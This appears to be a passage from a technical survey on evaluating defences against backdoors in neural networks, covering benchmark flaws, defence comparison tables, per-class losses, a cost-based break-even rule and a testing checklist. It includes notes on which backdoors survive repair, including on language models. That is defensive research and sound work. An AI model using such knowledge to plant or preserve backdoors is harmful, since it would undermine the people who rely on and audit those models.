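Unrealistic tuning is harder to spot. BackdoorBench chooses the pruning threshold for adversarial neuron pruning using the attack success rate on test images, which a defender can't measure without the trigger. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues replaced this choice with a rule that doesn't use the attack success rate. Adversarial neuron pruning then lowered accuracy on networks without a backdoor by an average of 6.4 points, up from 2.5.

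The last difference is how fully the network was trained before the defence was applied. Xu and colleagues traced BackdoorBench's undertrained networks to a single setting. For three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, training ends after 100 epochs, but the first planned cut in the learning rate comes at epoch 100, so it never happens. Fine-tuning later does some of the missing training, which the benchmark records as a gain in accuracy.

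Correcting the setting for one of these attacks changed the average effect of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation on clean networks from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Using the faulty setting in the BadNets runs changed a loss of 0.50 points to a gain of 2.08. The faulty setting can distort averages across attacks and claims that a defence improves on the original network, but it doesn't affect rankings within one attack, because every defence starts from the same network. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers proposing defences and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on these undertrained networks.

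### Four defences on the same networks in 2021

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* compares four defences on 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Each defence used the same 500 clean images, and the results are averages over five runs. The six attacks were BadNets, Blended, two input-aware attacks and two clean-label attacks, one of which adds a faint wave pattern. The first input-aware attack uses one target label for all classes, and the second uses a separate target label for each class. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), in per cent. The last column gives the average fall in each, in percentage points.

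| Defence | BadNets | Blended | Input-aware, one target | Input-aware, many targets | Clean-label | Clean-label, wave | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7, 100 | 94.8, 100 | 93.9, 98.5 | 94.1, 92.9 | 93.8, 99.9 | 93.6, 94.3 | – |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 90.5, 11.7 | 92.1, 47.2 | 88.7, 1.0 | 89.1, 1.4 | 91.3, 12.5 | 91.2, 0.4 | 3.53, 85.24 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 87.2, 3.0 | 89.0, 10.2 | 84.9, 1.7 | 83.8, 1.8 | 88.3, 1.2 | 88.6, 0.4 | 7.04, 94.55 |
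| Fine-pruning | 92.2, 5.3 | 92.4, 65.4 | 91.6, 20.7 | 92.3, 32.4 | 91.9, 3.4 | 91.6, 0.3 | 2.00, 76.33 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 86.0, 5.7 | 88.3, 13.6 | 86.3, 30.2 | 84.5, 35.2 | 86.9, 12.8 | 85.9, 0.5 | 7.70, 81.26 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 90.2, 0.5 | 93.4, 0.5 | 92.6, 0.9 | 92.8, 0.9 | 92.7, 4.0 | 93.4, 0.3 | 1.47, 96.44 |

Adversarial neuron pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) the most and lost the least accuracy. It was also faster than mode connectivity repair (which uses the curve between two networks), which took nearly five minutes, and fine-pruning, which took 24 minutes. Doubling the learning rate of fine-tuning reduced ASR by another 9 points, but it also doubled the accuracy loss, taking it over a 5-point limit.

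Wu and Wang developed the winning method, so the comparison among the other three may be more reliable, though even that is fragile. In this comparison, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 with 1% of the training data nearly eliminated the input-aware backdoor. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned at the same rate with five times as many clean images, but their network still gave two thirds of the triggered images the target label. The learning rate and the amount of clean data cannot explain this difference. Perhaps it comes from the batch size or from how the backdoored network was trained.

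### Larger benchmarks, different winners

BackdoorBench is the standard benchmark for comparing backdoor defences. By July 2024 it contained code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and Wu and colleagues had run 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences. They varied the dataset, the network design and the share of poisoned data, which gave 11,492 pairings of attack and defence.

The ranking of defences depends on how much of the training data is poisoned, so a defence that looks strong at 10% may be weak at 5%. For several defences, more poison made the backdoor stronger. But for fine-tuning, fine-pruning, neural attention distillation and Neural Cleanse, the attack success rate after the defence first rose with the poisoned share and then fell sharply. In one clean-label attack, the network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning when 5% of its training data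 was poisoned, but only 92% when 10% was. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second network had more left to learn from the clean images, so fine-tuning changed it more.

Rankings also change with the dataset. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues tested repairs using a clean set of 5% for each. The repairs included I-BAU, which looks for one pattern that fools the network when added to every clean image, then trains the network to resist it. A negative accuracy cost means that accuracy rose, which happened here mostly in networks that started with low accuracy.

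| Defence | CIFAR-10, ten attacks: accuracy cost, ASR | Tiny ImageNet, eight attacks: accuracy cost, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | –, 96% | –, 90% |
| Fine-tuning | −0.59, 39% | 0.60, 42% |
| Fine-pruning | −0.90, 22% | 8.12, 21% |
| Neural attention distillation | −0.25, 24% | 7.30, 25% |
| Neural Cleanse | 3.35, 63% | 1.62, 49% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.44, 30% | 14.08, 14% |
| I-BAU | 3.05, 6% | 3.93, 61% |
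| FT-SAM | −0.86, 2% | 4.17, 1% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning beat adversarial neuron pruning on both backdoor removal and accuracy, the opposite of the 2021 result. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial neuron pruning removed more of the backdoors than fine-pruning, but it cut accuracy by 14 points, a quarter of the networks' original 56%. I-BAU was second best at removing backdoors on CIFAR-10 and worst on Tiny ImageNet. FT-SAM came first on both datasets, though its own developers ran the test and allowed it a larger perturbation on Tiny ImageNet.

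In BackdoorBench, most defences show the same drop from small images to Tiny ImageNet. Recovering the correct label also gets harder as the number of classes grows. With Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, a network that no longer outputs the target label is more likely to output another wrong one.

Newer comparisons are larger or more varied. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) covers 16 repairs in 288 attack scenarios with three sizes of clean set, for a total of 122,236 experiments. In 2025, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, testing 16 defences of all types against five attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. They found that success on the easy datasets did not carry over to the hard ones.

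### Losses concentrated in one class

In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy individual classes lose under six repairs. For each attack and dataset, they started every repair from the same backdoored network and ran it three times with a 5% clean set. From each run, they kept the most accurate version with an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% or less. The table covers the BadNets attack and includes distance-driven detoxification, which pushes the weights away from their backdoored values.

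| Repair | CIFAR-10: average loss, worst class | CIFAR-100: average loss, worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.6, 2.6 | 0.6, 13.7 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.0, 1.6 | 0.6, 16.0 |
| Neural attention distillation | 6.7, 18.0 | 9.0, 30.3 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.2, 15.5 | 1.9, 52.0 |
| I-BAU | 2.3, 9.2 | 4.6, 29.0 |
| Distance-driven detoxification | 0.6, 3.8 | 7.7, 29.7 |

Adversarial neuron pruning lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.9 points, well within most limits on accuracy loss, but it lowered accuracy on one class by 52 points. A 52-point loss in one of 100 classes lowers the average by only about half a point. The affected class was the attacker's target in every run, presumably because pruning removed neurons that the network also used to recognise real members of that class.

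CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, and the measure picks the worst of 100 classes, so chance may explain part of the smaller losses, but it can't explain the 52-point loss. A defender who identifies the target class can't prevent the worst losses by protecting only that class, because in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target was never the worst-hit class.

Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy on one class falls. On German traffic signs with the input-aware backdoor, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered accuracy on one class by 25 points.

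Song and colleagues used the attack success rate to select the versions they kept, so a defender in practice should expect somewhat worse results. Even with this selection, neither fine-tuning nor neural attention distillation reduced the input-aware backdoor's success rate to 10% on any of the three datasets.

### One score for accuracy and attack success

Benchmarks often combine the two measures. Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rate, which BackdoorBench also uses:

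$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

The two Δ terms are the falls in ASR and in clean accuracy, written as fractions. Removing a perfect backdoor at no cost scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. For adversarial neuron pruning in the 2021 comparison,

$$\text{DER} = \frac{0.9644 - 0.0147 + 1}{2} = 0.975.$$

Fine-tuning scores 0.909 at the lower learning rate and 0.938 at the higher one, while fine-pruning scores 0.872 and mode connectivity repair 0.868. In tests by Hong and colleagues, random noise that lowered accuracy by 5 points reduced the attack success rate of any handmade backdoor by at most 2 points. That result scores at most 0.485, which is worse than leaving the network unchanged.

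The problem with the formula is that it gives a point of accuracy and a point of ASR the same weight. Fine-tuning scores higher at the learning rate that loses 7 points of accuracy than at the one that loses 3.5, whatever the network is for. A network so badly damaged that it gives every CIFAR-10 image the same non-target label has 10% accuracy and zero ASR. If it started from the 2021 averages, it would score 0.57, which is higher than the score for leaving the network unchanged.

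A smaller problem is that the zeros in the formula hide gains in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues included them because such gains are rare. Xu and colleagues checked 15 of BackdoorBench's published results for the three undertrained attacks and found gains in 13. Such a gain is a useful sign that the starting network was poor, but the score omits it.

### When a defence pays for itself

A better rule uses the defender's own costs. Suppose the network handles $N_o$ ordinary inputs and $N_t$ triggered ones. A mistake on an ordinary input costs $c_o$, and a successful attack costs $c_t$. A defence with accuracy cost $a$ and ASR reduction $s$ adds about $N_o a$ mistakes and stops about $N_t s$ attacks. It pays if the attacks it stops would have cost more than the mistakes it adds:

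$$N_t\, s\, c_t > N_o\, a\, c_o, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{N_t\, c_t}{N_o\, c_o} > \frac{a}{s}.$$

The left side of the second form is the ratio of triggered to ordinary inputs, weighted by how serious each kind of error is. The right side depends only on the defence and is its break-even point.

| Defence | Extra mistakes per million ordinary inputs | Attacks stopped per 1,000 triggered inputs | Break-even point |
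|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 14,700 | 964 | 1.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 20,000 | 763 | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 35,300 | 852 | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 70,400 | 946 | 7.4% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 77,000 | 813 | 9.5% |
| Random noise, handmade backdoors | 50,000 | at most 20 | at least 250% |

If an ordinary mistake costs $1 and a successful attack costs $1,000, adversarial neuron pruning saves money when there are more than about 15 triggered images per million ordinary ones. The noise would need at least 2,500 triggered images per million to save money.

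The break-even point compares a defence with doing nothing. To choose between two defences, the defender divides the extra accuracy loss by the extra ASR reduction. Switching from fine-pruning to fine-tuning at the lower learning rate lowers accuracy by another 1.53 points and ASR by another 8.91 points, so it is worthwhile only if the cost-weighted ratio is above 17%. Doubling the learning rate after that is worthwhile only above 38%. Adversarial neuron pruning beat the other methods on both accuracy and ASR in this test, so none of them would be the better choice at any ratio.

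The rule treats the number of triggered inputs as fixed, but an attacker can choose it. After adversarial neuron pruning, the average ASR in 2021 was 1.2%. At that rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. If one success is enough to do the damage, a low ASR offers much less protection than it appears to in the table.

The defender also has to allow for the chance that the network has no backdoor. If $p$ is the probability that it has one, and $a_0$ is the accuracy cost on a clean network, the break-even point becomes

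$$\frac{(1-p)\,a_0 + p\,a}{p\,s}.$$

Xu and colleagues measured how much each method lowered accuracy on clean and backdoored networks, using BackdoorBench's BadNets settings. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.13 points on clean networks and 1.01 on backdoored ones, and adversarial neuron pruning lowered it by 2.5 and 6.5. If one network in a hundred has a backdoor and both methods remove it completely, fine-tuning breaks even when the triggered inputs expected in a backdoored network equal about 14% of the clean inputs. For adversarial neuron pruning, the figure is about 253%.

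Other repairs in the same test lowered the accuracy of clean networks by between 0.33 points (neural attention distillation) and 5.7 points (I-BAU). Fine-tuning reduces accuracy only slightly, but it is of little use against backdoors that are harder to remove than BadNets.

### How much accuracy to spend

Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested defences on ImageNet against a backdoor that could make the model assign an image to any of the 1,000 classes, depending on the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning fell roughly linearly as they allowed a larger loss of accuracy. When they limited that loss to 2 points, fine-tuning, fine-pruning, neural attention distillation and Neural Cleanse each lowered the ASR by at most 10 points, and usually by less than 1 point when the attacker had poisoned at least 5,000 images.

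If ASR falls in a straight line as accuracy is lost, each further point of lost accuracy reduces ASR by the same amount. Under the break-even rule, if losing the first point is worthwhile, so is losing every other point up to the limit, and the curve gives no reason to stop earlier. For the version with 2,000 poisoned images, fine-tuning removed 9.8 points of ASR within the 2-point limit on accuracy loss, which gives a break-even point of at most 20%. With 8,000 poisoned images, it removed 0.2 points, and the break-even point could be as high as 1,000%.

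Other defences have different curves. Pruning can remove an ordinary backdoor almost all at once, as in the 2018 tests, so stopping slightly too early leaves it intact. Neural Cleanse loses so little accuracy that allowing a larger loss doesn't help it.

With more clean data, a defender can remove a backdoor without accepting a larger loss of accuracy. Schneider and colleagues completely removed the backdoor planted with 2,000 poisoned images, within the same 2-point limit, by fine-tuning on about 40% of the clean training set. That is 512,466 images, far more than most defenders could check by hand.

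### Choosing by what the defender has

Most of the options need something the defender doesn't have, so they can be ruled out before comparing accuracy. The accuracy losses below are averages from the tests described in this and earlier sections, and most were measured on small images.

| What the defender has | Defence to try first | Accuracy cost in tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished network | Channel Lipschitz pruning | 0.7 to 1.0 points | No way to check the threshold |
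| A network about to be rounded to 8 bits | Noise of about one rounding step | Almost none | Works only on backdoors hidden in the rounding |
| About 500 clean images | FT-SAM | 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 | Unreliable on larger images |
| A clean set of 5% | FT-SAM | About 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 4.2 on Tiny ImageNet | Further tuning can restore the backdoor |
| A clean set, and users who will tune the network again | Path-aware minimisation | 1.9 to 7.2 points on CIFAR-10 | Later tests were much worse than the first |
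| A clean copy of all the training data | Retraining from scratch | None | Computing time |
| Training data with a few unknown poisoned examples | A vote of networks trained on separate parts | 17 points on ImageNet with three parts | Conspicuous triggers survive |
| A federated server with its own clean images | FLAME with fine-tuning | 0.2 to 5 points for FLAME alone | Many servers have no clean images |
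| Models from several independent suppliers | A majority vote | None expected | Running costs, and base models in common |
| Several language models tuned from one base | Averaging their weights | Under 1 point on most tasks | Partners may share the backdoor |
| One suspect language model and its clean base | ProtoPurify | 1.5 to 2.5 points | Can't clean the base model |

FT-SAM comes before adversarial neuron pruning in the table because its results have varied less between papers and its main setting is easier to choose. It is only somewhat more consistent, since it has also left some backdoors almost untouched.

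A defender who suspects that the supplier edited the weights by hand should look first at retraining or independent models. Handmade backdoors mostly survived the older repairs, and few researchers have tested the newer repairs against them. If neither option is available and a successful attack would be very harmful, the safest choice may be to reject the network.

### A checklist for testing a defence

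These steps apply to a defender who plants practice backdoors to test a method, and to a reader judging someone else's results.

1. Fix the accuracy budget before running anything, and set a separate limit for the worst class.
2. Choose thresholds and learning rates without looking at the ASR.
3. Test several attacks, including Blended, at least one with hand-edited weights and, if possible, one whose designer knows the defence. Use images and networks of the size the defender will deploy.
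4. Try the same triggers on a clean network to get a baseline for the ASR.
5. Run the defence on the clean network as well, and record the accuracy cost there separately.
6. Repeat everything with different random seeds. Over 11 runs, the 95% interval for the cost of adversarial neuron pruning on clean networks ran from 0.4 to 4.6 points.
7. Tune the repaired network a little further on data with a few triggered examples, then measure the ASR again. Do the same to a network that never had a backdoor, to see how quickly it learns the trigger from nothing.
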